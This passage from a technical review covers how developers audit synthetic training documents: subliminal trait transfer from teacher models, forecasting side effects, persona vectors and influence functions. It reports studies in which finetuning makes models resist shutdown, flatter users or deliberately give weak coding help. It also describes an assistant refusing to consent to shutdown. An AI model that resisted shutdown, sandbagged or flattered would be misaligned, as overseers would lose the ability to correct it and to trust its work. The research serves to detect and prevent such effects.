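| Training | A LoRA add-on and about 10,000 examples | Probably all parameters and up to hundreds of millions of tokens |
| Other data | None | Ordinary text alongside, then post-training |

The successor's starting parameters probably matter most. If the developer pretrains the successor from new random parameters, the theorem does not apply, and the results on different base models suggest weak transfer at most. But a developer may instead turn a base model into an assistant, have the assistant write documents, and train the same base model on them, so that teacher and student share a starting point. The signal can be readable even if the two models are not identical. Blank and colleagues found that directions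 from each of two Olmo 3 models, trained differently from the same base, helped predict the other's text.

In that situation, Δ in the theorem is everything that post-training changed in the teacher. This change is not small, so the theorem is only a rough guide. It suggests the documents could pass on the teacher's good traits along with its bad ones. A student might become more honest partly because an honest model wrote its documents, whatever the documents were about. An auditor would then overestimate the content's effect, and the same specification might work less well with another teacher.

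The amount of text makes hidden transfer more plausible. The constitution corpus has 300 million tokens, while a million number lists contain at most tens of millions, and a varied corpus repeats itself less than 10,000 examples do. However, the effect vanished without chat markers in Nief and colleagues' tests, so the document format makes transfer less plausible. For documents of this kind, it is unknown how much ordinary text would dilute the signal or whether a trait acquired this way would survive post-training.

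### Checks on the teacher

Most of the checks below are inferences from experiments on simple preferences. The studies named here tested parts of these checks, but not on documents meant to shape an AI's character.

A developer could have the same teacher write neutral documents, for instance about gardening or rail timetables, and train a control model on them. With B again as the rate of some behaviour,

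B(teacher's target documents) − B(teacher's neutral documents)

estimates the effect of the content, because both corpora carry whatever the teacher passes on. To estimate what the teacher passes on, the developer needs a third run:

B(teacher's neutral documents) − B(human-written documents on the same subjects)

Lowet and Kurzeja's constitution and handbook corpora can already be used for the first comparison because the same model wrote both. Using a control trained on ordinary web text would mix the two effects.

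Gisler and colleagues and Yanagisawa and colleagues both gave the teacher its trait through a prompt, so they could get neutral text from the same teacher by leaving the prompt out. A developer cannot remove a trait it does not know about in this way, which is why the comparison with human-written text matters. Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that neutral text can shift a preference by chance, especially one the model already expresses often, so a developer would need several runs to tell such shifts from a real effect.

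Auditors can also give the same specification to a teacher from another model family. If both sets of documents change the student in the same way, the specification is a more likely cause than either teacher. If only one set gives the student an unwanted habit, the teacher that wrote it is the likely source. The comparison cannot reveal a bias that both teachers share, and differences in how well the teachers write could also affect the results.

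Having another model rewrite the documents is a less certain remedy. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, Claude wrote the original sentences, but the student acquired the preference of the model that paraphrased them. Rewriting can therefore introduce the rewriter's traits even if it removes the writer's. In Anthropic's pipeline, a fresh copy of the same model does the rewriting, so the teacher stays the same, although this step greatly improved the advice data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested both a teacher from another model family and rewriting by another model, and neither reliably stopped transfer.

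Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success by changing the training. They added a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, kept it at full strength for the first of three passes over the data, and then reduced it to zero. With number lists, the average rise in the probability of the teacher's animal fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. With maths solutions, it fell from 3.3 to 0.9, while maths accuracy still rose by 22 points, compared with 23 without the penalty. Rewording the requests in the data often failed to prevent transfer. The penalty might also suppress the intended effect of documents about character, because those documents, unlike maths solutions, are meant to change the model's dispositions.

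Auditors can also examine the trained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from the changes in a student's weights, without access to the training data. Tests of behaviour should record probabilities as well as answers. In one run in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps while the student almost never gave that answer. Yanagisawa and colleagues saw some preferences rise and then fall during training, which a test at the end would miss.

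The check that takes the least effort is to test the teacher before it writes anything. Gisler and colleagues suggest this may still work where inspecting the text does not. The developer can give the teacher the same honeypot evaluations and ledgers with hidden errors that it plans to give the student. Zhao and Zhong's results are a reason to also test for related traits. If the teacher flatters users, for example, the audit of the student should also cover false reassurance and reluctance to correct mistakes.

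## Predicting side effects by reading the data before training

A control run reveals a side effect only after the developer has paid for the training, so finding the problem in the corpus beforehand would be cheaper. Researchers have tested how well people and language models can predict side effects by reading the data, and whether a model's activations predict them better.

### What readers can foresee

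The largest test is in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, which presents 6,575 chat datasets, most with 150 requests and answers. Finetuning a model on any one of them makes it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or treating drunk driving as normal. Many datasets read like ordinary training data. For example, a model finetuned on one set of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

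Twenty-one machine-learning researchers, most of them doctoral students, were each given eight datasets and a list of behaviours, and predicted which behaviour training on each dataset would cause. They saw ten examples from each dataset at first and could open the rest. Most datasets caused several of the listed behaviours, and any of these counted as correct, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The participants were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

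Much of the model's score came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 43 of the 64 datasets in the study caused. The model usually gave this answer when it didn't name the behaviour for which the dataset was selected, and it accounted for 44 of the 56 correct answers of that kind. Someone who gave it every time without opening a dataset would have scored about 67%, which is better than the participants did. The model did read the data better than the participants, though. If only the selected behaviour counts as correct, it scored 57% and they scored 21%, while guessing would score 12.5%.

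An auditor's task is harder because there is no list of eight behaviours and no assurance that the data cause any of them. When Claude Opus 4.8 read the datasets without a list and offered up to four guesses for each, its best guess fully matched the selected behaviour for 19% of datasets and partly matched it for another 37%. Accuracy could be higher on an ordinary corpus, because this collection favours effects that readers do not expect.

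Some of the effects are also unstable, which limits how well any reader could predict them. When the researchers retrained a model on 540 datasets from an extended version of the collection, only 66% of the datasets again met their criterion for causing the selected behaviour. Of those that did, 96% also caused at least one of the 17 other behaviours tested.

### Trial runs on a small model

If reading the data doesn't reveal its side effects, a developer can train a small model on it and test for them. The researchers had selected the datasets using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, then finetuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each dataset. The selected behaviour became significantly more common in all five models for 72% of the datasets, but for only 53% of those whose effect none of three model readers had guessed. A trial run can therefore catch effects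 that a reader misses, but those effects are less likely to appear in every model.

The largest of these models is far smaller than a commercial one, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect of documents can depend on model size. Mukherjee and colleagues found a regular relationship between how often models give bad advice on the training subject and how often they give it on other subjects. A developer could use this relationship to extend the results of a trial run to subjects it did not test. But the method starts from rates measured in finetuned models, so it cannot replace the trial run.

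### Forecasts from four signals

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether finetuning a particular model on a given dataset would make a specific failure, such as deception or sycophancy, more common. This is closer to the question a developer has.

The researchers finetuned 17 models on various combinations of 32 chat datasets. Some datasets had a narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the user. Others contained harmless questions and answers, or real chat data with different amounts of bad material mixed in. The researchers tested for 16 kinds of failure, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the bad answers significantly more often than before finetuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless finetuning would explain.

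Their forecasting system uses four signals, all of which are available before the model trains on the data:

- α is how often this kind of failure emerged in earlier training runs, which used weaker models and other datasets.
- γ is how coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure. One language model samples the data and writes a short report, and another reads the report and gives a score from 0 to 100.
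- B is the highest γ that the dataset gets for any kind of failure. It serves as a warning of emergent misalignment.
- b is how often the model chooses the bad answers before training.

The system rescales each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combines them by logistic regression:

p(failure emerges) = σ(−1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b)

As in the probe formula earlier, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights come from training runs on the 12 weakest models. If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. Raising γ and B, which usually rise together, by one standard deviation brings it to 48%, and raising α as well brings it to 71%.

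The term for γ has a minus sign because γ and B nearly duplicate each other. The regression gives B too much weight, and subtracting γ corrects for it. The minus sign doesn't mean that a coherent push towards a failure makes the failure less likely. The forecasts are just as good without γ.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 426 cases involving the five strongest models and datasets it had not seen. One of their measures, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The system scored 0.801, while frontier models asked directly for a probability scored at most 0.653. Models that forecast their own behaviour after training scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

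AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a system can do well on it even if all its probabilities are far too high. The Brier score checks the probabilities themselves:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04 if the failure emerges and 0.64 if it does not. The system scored 0.134, moderately better than the roughly 0.17 a forecaster would get by always answering 22%, the approximate share of test cases in which failures emerged. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the four signals in its prompt, it ranked the cases almost as well as the system did, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of the constant forecast.

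These results can be reconciled with GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% in the reading test because the tasks differed. The reading test required the model to choose which behaviour each dataset changed, given that it changed some behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' test, the model had to judge whether a change would happen at all and be large enough to count.

Much of the system's performance comes from signals that do not depend on the dataset's content. It reached an AUROC of 0.736 using only α and b. Reading the data helped more when comparing how likely different datasets are to cause a given failure, which is the comparison a developer would want to make. It raised AUROC, computed separately for each kind of failure and then averaged, from 0.700 to 0.792.

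### Filtering by the forecast

A forecast is more useful if it also helps a developer fix the data. Chen and colleagues gave the forecasts and the reasons for them to a language model, which removed 244 of the 1,000 chats in a sample of UltraChat, a public dataset. As a control, they removed 244 chats at random. The table shows, in percentage points, how much finetuning on each version raised the rate of bad answers to the multiple-choice questions.

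| Model | All 1,000 chats | Filtered by forecast | Filtered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering by forecast helped all three models by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and random removal worked better for GPT-4.1. The researchers have not tested any explanation for the GPT-4.1 result.

The benefit of filtering was unclear in open conversation. An auditor model held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge scored how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average score was 2.82 before finetuning, 2.95 after finetuning on all the chats, and 2.91 after finetuning on the filtered chats. The difference between the last two scores could easily be due to chance.

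UltraChat may contain little that causes harm. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the chats with flattering business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment on the multiple-choice questions by 26% in one model and 59% in another. The filter also misses a lot, so a developer should not assume that a filtered dataset is clean. In a mixture with known bad examples, a classifier with the forecasts found only 21% of the chats in which the assistant deliberately gave weak help with coding, compared with 2% without them.

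### Projection difference

Other methods measure how a model's activations respond to the data, which might reveal signals that no reader would notice. Several use a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as dishonesty. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a typical way to construct one. A model answers 20 questions twice, once when told to show the trait and once when told to show its opposite. A judge discards answers that are incoherent or do not follow the instructions. The vector is the average activation over the tokens of the answers that show the trait, minus the average over the tokens of the answers that show its opposite.

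In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues use such a vector to screen training data. Their measure, the projection difference, compares each answer in the data with the answer the model would have given anyway:

ΔP = average over examples of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v̂

Here x is the request, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the untrained model's own answer. The function a gives the average activation over an answer's tokens, and v̂ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. A positive result suggests that training will strengthen the trait.

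An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for dishonesty and the data contain two training examples, one about gardening and one about fraud.

| Request | Answer in the data | Model's own answer | Difference | Difference · v̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | (3, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Fraud | (1, 4) | (3, 3) | (−2, 1) | −0.4 |

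The projection difference is the average of 1.4 and −0.4, which is 0.5, so the dataset pushes the model slightly towards dishonesty. Without the subtraction, the fraud answer would look worse than the gardening answer, because it projects to 3.8 and the gardening answer to 3.4. But the model's own answer about fraud projects to 4.2, perhaps because any discussion of fraud activates this direction. Training on the fraud example would therefore make the model less dishonest, so the gardening example is the more concerning one.

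### Simulating the training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to imitate the effect of training without changing any parameters. They run the untrained model on each training example, record the activations at the last token, and average them to get a vector h. They then ask the model test questions while adding h to its activations at every layer:

new activation = old activation + c · h

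where c sets the strength. Their main test used data from teachers with a hidden preference, of the kind that causes subliminal learning. GPT-4o found no sign of the preference in these data, even when its prompt described what to look for. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred subject.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
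| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. It greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan, and it predicted a rise for New York, but that figure fell steeply. Finetuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference also lowered the New York figure, so finetuning in general may have caused the fall.

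The way the researchers chose c makes even the good predictions less impressive. For each task, they tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the one that brought out the preference most strongly while the model still wrote coherently. This procedure favours predictions of an increase. An auditor who does not know which trait to look for also could not tune c this way.

The method takes about 450 seconds on one GPU for the panda data, compared with about 2,500 for finetuning. For Reagan, four examples were enough to predict a rise. But every example in these datasets came from a teacher with the preference, and Wang, Xu and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder.

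### Features that separate better answers from worse ones

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made more accurate predictions using preference data. Such data pairs each request with a preferred answer and a rejected one, so it already contains the answers to compare. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Their method groups related features and measures how much more often each group is active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Training should then shift the model's own answers in the same direction.

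They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 such pairs. The predicted shifts matched the actual ones with an R² of 0.9. For shifts tied to a particular kind of request, the R² was 0.58, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method also found problems that a developer might not think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the research, gives several examples:

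- Many preferred answers went along with harmful requests framed as fiction. After training, the model complied with more harmful requests.
- The model gave many more links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, but almost all of the addresses were invented.
- Flattery hardly changed on general tests, but it increased in replies to nonsensical questions about physics.

Removing or offsetting the responsible data restored the refusals, but it only partly fixed the invented links and the flattery.

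The R² of 0.9 was measured on requests from the same dataset the model trained on, so it shows that the method can predict what the model learns from that data. It does not show that the method can predict how the model will act in situations unlike those in the dataset, which is mainly what an audit of documents about an AI's character depends on.

### What would have to change for documents

The experiments described here used chats or other requests with answers, and *Persona Vectors* also relies on answers to requests. Documents have no request to give the untrained model and no rejected answer to compare against, so most of these methods would need changes. Goodfire plans to extend its method to supervised finetuning and midtraining.

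A human or a language model can read a document as easily as a chat, but the conduct in a document is harder to interpret. The reader has to identify which character is the AI and judge whether the trained model will behave like that character, whereas in a chat the assistant's conduct is in its answers.

The forecasting system would also need new weights, since Chen and colleagues estimated theirs from 154 finetuning runs on chats. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the old weights could mislead. A reader would probably give its documents about badly behaved AIs high scores for γ and B, but training on them improved some results.

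To calculate the projection difference, a developer could create the missing comparison by giving the untrained model the beginning of a document and letting it write the rest. For the first bookkeeping newsletter, the model might get everything up to "In the third week" and then write its own account of what the assistant did. The developer would compare that ending with the original. This comparison suits document training because next-token training moves a model away from its own continuation and towards the one in the text. The developer could instead compare the corpus with neutral documents from the same teacher, which would also cancel out much of the teacher's style.

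Averaging over a whole document could also make it look as if it teaches dishonesty when a clerk lies and the AI reports the lie. The average should therefore cover only the passages about the AI. Even then, a persona vector made from an assistant's own answers might respond to any mention of dishonesty, whoever is dishonest and whether or not the text approves. The two bookkeeping newsletters can be used to check for this, because they share a subject but differ in what the assistant does. If the vector does not separate many such pairs, it will not be much use on the full corpus.

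The developer also has to choose which model's activations to measure. Developers usually train a base model on the documents rather than a finished assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took persona vectors from different points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B and added them to the later chat model. For one trait, vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had no significant effect, but those from about 3 trillion tokens onwards raised a judge's score for the trait by 8.5 to 13 points. A base model late in pretraining may therefore have a usable direction for a trait, though strengthening a trait by adding a vector is easier than predicting what training will do.

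Wang, Xu and colleagues' method needs no comparison text and would run on documents without modification. But the last token of a newsletter may reveal more about how newsletters end than about the AI in the story. Subtracting the average for neutral newsletters from the same teacher would remove some of the format's influence.

Later training is a problem for all of these methods. The experiments here measured each model immediately after it trained on the data, but a model trained on documents in midtraining still has to go through all of post-training. Almost any forecaster would flag O'Brien and colleagues' documents full of dangerous advice as harmful, yet those documents protected the model during later finetuning. To predict such a result, a forecaster would need to know what the later training contains and learn from models that had been through both stages. Each of those models costs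 far more to produce than a finetuning run on 1,000 chats.

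## Influence functions and other ways to trace behaviour to documents

A developer who discovers an unwanted habit after training needs to know which documents to remove or rewrite. For example, a model trained on the bookkeeping newsletters might start reporting errors it never made. Data attribution gives each document a score for how much it contributed to that habit. The score should reflect how the model's behaviour would differ if that document had been absent and the rest of training had stayed the same.

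*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses "leave-one-out effect" to mean the change in a model's behaviour when one document is left out of training. Measuring it directly takes a new training run for every document. An influence function estimates it from one trained model by calculating how the model would change if the document had slightly more or less weight in training.

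### Deriving the formula

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation here follows *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z when the model has parameters θ. Training on N documents finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss, J(θ). Now give one document z a small extra weight ε:

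θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Each document already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so ε = −1/N removes z completely. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which means that

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

This describes how the parameters move, but the developer wants to know about behaviour. Let f(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule,

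influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The formula has three parts:

- ∇f(θ*) is the query gradient. It lists how much f rises for each unit increase in each parameter.
- ∇L(z, θ*) is the document's gradient, the same list for the loss on the document. Training lowers this loss, hence the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average loss with one row and one column per parameter. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse enlarges movements in flat directions, where the other documents hardly resist a change, and shrinks movements in steep ones.

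A positive influence means the document raised f. Multiplying the influence by −1/N gives an estimate of how much f would change if the document were absent. Without the Hessian, the formula reduces to a dot product of two gradients, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to explain why learning a definition helps a model answer a question.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², and the data are 0, 0 and 3. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the data, so θ* = 1. How much does the model depend on the 3?

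Here the behaviour of interest is θ itself, so the query gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every data point, so H = 1. The loss gradient for the data point 3 is θ* − x = 1 − 3 = −2, so its influence is −(1 × 1 × −2) = 2. Removing this point, one of three, means setting ε to −1/3, which changes θ by about −0.67. The formula therefore predicts a new optimum of about 0.33, but retraining on the two remaining zeros gives 0.

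The exact solution for any weight shows where the error comes from:

θ(ε) = (1 + 3ε) / (1 + ε)

The influence function follows a straight line that touches this curve at ε = 0, and the curve bends away from the line before ε reaches −1/3. The estimate is therefore local, meaning that it is accurate for small changes in weight and less accurate for large ones. The curve bends because removing the 3 also removes a third of the loss's curvature, which lowers the Hessian from 1 to 2/3. Dividing the predicted change of −0.67 by 2/3 gives the true change of −1.

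In this simple model, the predicted effect of removing k of N data points is too small by a fraction k/N. For one document in 40,000, the error is negligible. But if a developer adds up the influences of half the corpus, the total is only half the true change. Auditors often want to know how much a whole type of document contributed, and the formula is least reliable for that question.

### Why large models break the assumptions

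Size is the most obvious obstacle. The Hessian of a 52-billion-parameter model has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Developers usually stop training before that, and a large model's parameters can move in many directions without changing the loss, which leaves the Hessian with no inverse. The loss may also curve downwards in other directions, and there the formula gives a parameter change with the wrong sign.

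Grosse and colleagues deal with this by replacing H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never curves downwards, and λ is a small constant added to the curvature in every direction so that none is completely flat. This makes the calculation possible, but the formula now estimates how the finished model would shift if the document had slightly more or less weight while a penalty kept the model's parameters and outputs close to their current values. A document that redirected training early on could have a much larger effect than this estimate suggests. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

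The derivation of influence functions treats training as one optimisation over one dataset, but a released model goes through several stages with different data and objectives. This difference matters for documents used in midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues' documents worked by changing what the model learned from later finetuning, and a calculation around the final parameters may miss that kind of effect. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models and left the combination of pretraining and finetuning to future work.

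Documents also interact. If two newsletters teach the same lesson and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, but removing both undoes it. Adding up individual influences does not account for this. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples that reflects how closely their effects on the behaviour align. They found that this better predicted the effects of removing groups, but they tested those predictions only on small models.

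Even the true leave-one-out effect is hard to pin down, because it can be smaller than the chance difference between two training runs.

### How EK-FAC approximates the Hessian

Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible for large language models with a four-step method, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

1. Treat the layers as independent. The table of curvature then splits into separate blocks, one for each layer's matrix of parameters.
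2. Split each block into two small matrices. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's parameters is the product b aᵀ, where a lists the layer's inputs and b is the gradient at its outputs. If a and b are statistically independent, the averages A = mean(a aᵀ) and B = mean(b bᵀ) are enough to reconstruct the block.
3. Correct the curvature. A and B together define a set of directions for the layer, built from their eigenvectors. The independence assumption in step 2 gives only a rough value for the curvature along each direction, so EK-FAC measures it from the model's gradients instead.
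4. Divide. To apply the inverse, express the query gradient in these directions, divide each component by the measured curvature plus λ, and convert the result back.

This greatly reduces the number of entries to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its full block would have 16 trillion entries. A has 1 million, B has 16 million, and the corrected curvatures add 4 million, for a total of 21 million. Step 4 then divides each component by its curvature plus λ. If λ is 0.1, a component of 1 becomes 0.1 where the curvature is 9.9 and 10 where the curvature is zero.

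The developer fits the EK-FAC approximation once per model and applies it once per query. Scoring each document then takes only that document's gradient and a dot product. On small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older iterative method and much faster. Grosse and colleagues measured accuracy by how well the estimates answered the modified question about the finished model, not by how well they predicted the results of retraining.

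Calculating a gradient for every document in a pretraining corpus would still take about as much compute as pretraining. For the constitution corpus of 300 million tokens, it should take roughly as much as one training pass over that corpus, which is feasible for a developer. But a developer who searches only the synthetic documents cannot tell whether ordinary web text or the finetuning chats contributed more to the behaviour.

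### Repeated content

Synthetic corpora are hard for these methods because they express the same few facts in thousands of documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this by finetuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They then asked the model about a fact and checked how many of the documents stating that fact ranked at the top. EK-FAC found 70% of them when each fact had one document, but 45% when each had 50 differently worded documents. TRAK, another gradient-based method, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

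They trace much of the problem to how document scores average over tokens. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and the rest add noise. The usual training loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so the words that express a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing to the document's score. When Yu and colleagues dropped this factor by using the gradient on the right, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

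All the questions in this test had one-token answers. A disposition may be spread over a whole story, so ten tokens could be too few. Grosse and colleagues skipped passages whose influence came from a handful of tokens, treating them as probably spurious because they often looked irrelevant. An auditor should look at both rankings before deciding which documents to ignore.

### The shutdown passages

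In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most queries, they searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text. In their best-known query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning.

For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about a coalition crisis in Israel. For the largest model, the top passage was science fiction in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, learns that its human companions have to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert, facing a snake. A reviewer looking for stories about disobedient AIs might flag the Hal story but would have no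 reason to flag the one about the desert.

In larger models, the influential passages for other queries were also more abstractly related to the text. When the assistant invented a comic career for Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister, the smallest model's top passages shared keywords with the answer, while the largest model's included political satire and parodies. English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown query in the smallest model, but their influence increased with model size. An audit of a small model may therefore identify different documents from an audit of the model the developer plans to release.

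No single passage accounted for a response. In the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and an influence of 0.1 means one extra copy of the passage would make the whole answer about 11% more likely. Passages describing similar behaviour dominated the results for queries in which the assistant played a misaligned AI. Grosse and colleagues take this as evidence that the assistant was imitating its training text rather than planning. However, the replies came from a larger, finetuned assistant, so the passages can help explain why the model could produce such a reply but not why the assistant gave it.

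Influence also depended strongly on word order. The researchers invented the fact that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and tested which sentences would make the model more likely to complete it with the name. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a high influence, even when reworded. Sentences that began with the name had much less, and removing the office from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent words it has read and its upper layers represent words it is about to predict, so the two orders train different parameters.

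The experiments tested the influence formula and not actual training, which might generalise across word orders in ways the formula does not capture. An auditor could therefore get different scores for "the assistant reports the error whenever it finds a duplicate invoice" and a sentence that puts the invoice first, even if training on either has the same effect.

### How to ask about a value

An influence function is used to explain a number f, but no single answer fully expresses a value such as honesty. Suppose f is the log-probability of "I entered this invoice twice and have told the client." The highest-ranked documents might be about invoices, clients or polite emails, because all of these make the sentence more likely.

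One remedy is to compare two answers that differ only in the conduct of interest:

f = log p(reports the error | situation) − log p(hides the error | situation)

A document that only teaches bookkeeping vocabulary raises both terms, so its effect largely cancels out. Sindlinger and colleagues use this kind of contrast for grammar, with pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Ranking documents by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for some kinds of grammar, but the contrast was essential for reflexive pronouns like these.

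A pair still covers only one situation, while a value should appear in many. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, built a broader query to study emergent misalignment. They asked a model 44 questions, sampled ten answers to each, and had an LLM judge score every answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). The query gradient is then

∇f = average of (s − s̄) ∇log p(answer | question)

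where s is an answer's score and s̄ is the average score for that question. If four answers score 9, 8, 2 and 1, the average is 5 and the weights are +4, +3, −3 and −4. Documents that make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely get a positive influence. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English, tend to cancel out.

For the bookkeeping model, the questions could be sets of accounts with and without errors, and the judge could score whether the assistant's report matches the facts. Rare behaviour is a problem for this method because if all ten answers to a question get the same score, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing. A developer tracing a habit that appears once in a thousand conversations would need many more samples, or a pair of answers written by hand.

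### Asking about a direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, published in February, avoid relying on the wording of an answer. They choose a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as a persona vector or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, and set

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) is the activation at one layer for a test input x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. The score now estimates how much each document strengthens the model's internal representation of the trait, instead of how much it raises the probability of certain words.

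In one example, a finetuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence traced it to examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, most of them from the harmful part of the data.

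Kowal and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, and then retrained it without the highest-ranked examples. On all four, this reduced an "evil" score more when the examples were ranked by Concept Influence than by ordinary influence functions. Retraining on only the highest-ranked examples raised the score. For insecure code, it rose from about 1 out of 100 with the full dataset to about 10.

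The method still needs a direction that separates an AI's own dishonesty from mere mentions of lying.

### Cheaper substitutes

Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues show that two much faster methods approximate it. Ignoring the Hessian and how parameters affect activations gives roughly the first method, the projection difference. Also leaving out the model's own version of the text gives the second, which they call a vector filter. They timed each method on 1,000 examples, excluding the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian.

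| Method | What the score measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on an answer's probability | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on activation along v | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | v · (activation on the text − activation on the model's own version) | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | v · activation on the text | 57 seconds |

The vector filter is essentially a probe. It was the best method for selecting safe examples from a real dataset of assistant conversations, but it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of school maths mistakes, perhaps because a wrong sum has little visible connection with an evil character. Kowal and colleagues recommend the fast methods when the training data resemble the test, and the slower ones when they differ a lot. Training documents about an AI probably differ a lot from a test of an agent's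 conduct in a company's accounts, which would call for the slower methods.

Several other methods leave out different parts of the calculation:

- **Gradient similarity** compares the gradients of the query and the document without the Hessian, usually after compressing them. Many versions divide each gradient by its length so that unusually large ones do not dominate. Sindlinger and colleagues think this gave too much weight to very short texts in their study, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."
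- **Representation similarity** compares the model's activations on the query with its activations on each document. It is fast, but *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that similarity methods lack the theoretical basis of influence functions. A document can resemble an answer without having taught the model anything.
- **Similarity of activation differences** addresses part of that problem. The developer subtracts the activations for good answers from those for bad ones, and separately subtracts the activations for the model's own continuation from those for the document. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two differences. This removes much of what the texts have in common, such as their topic.
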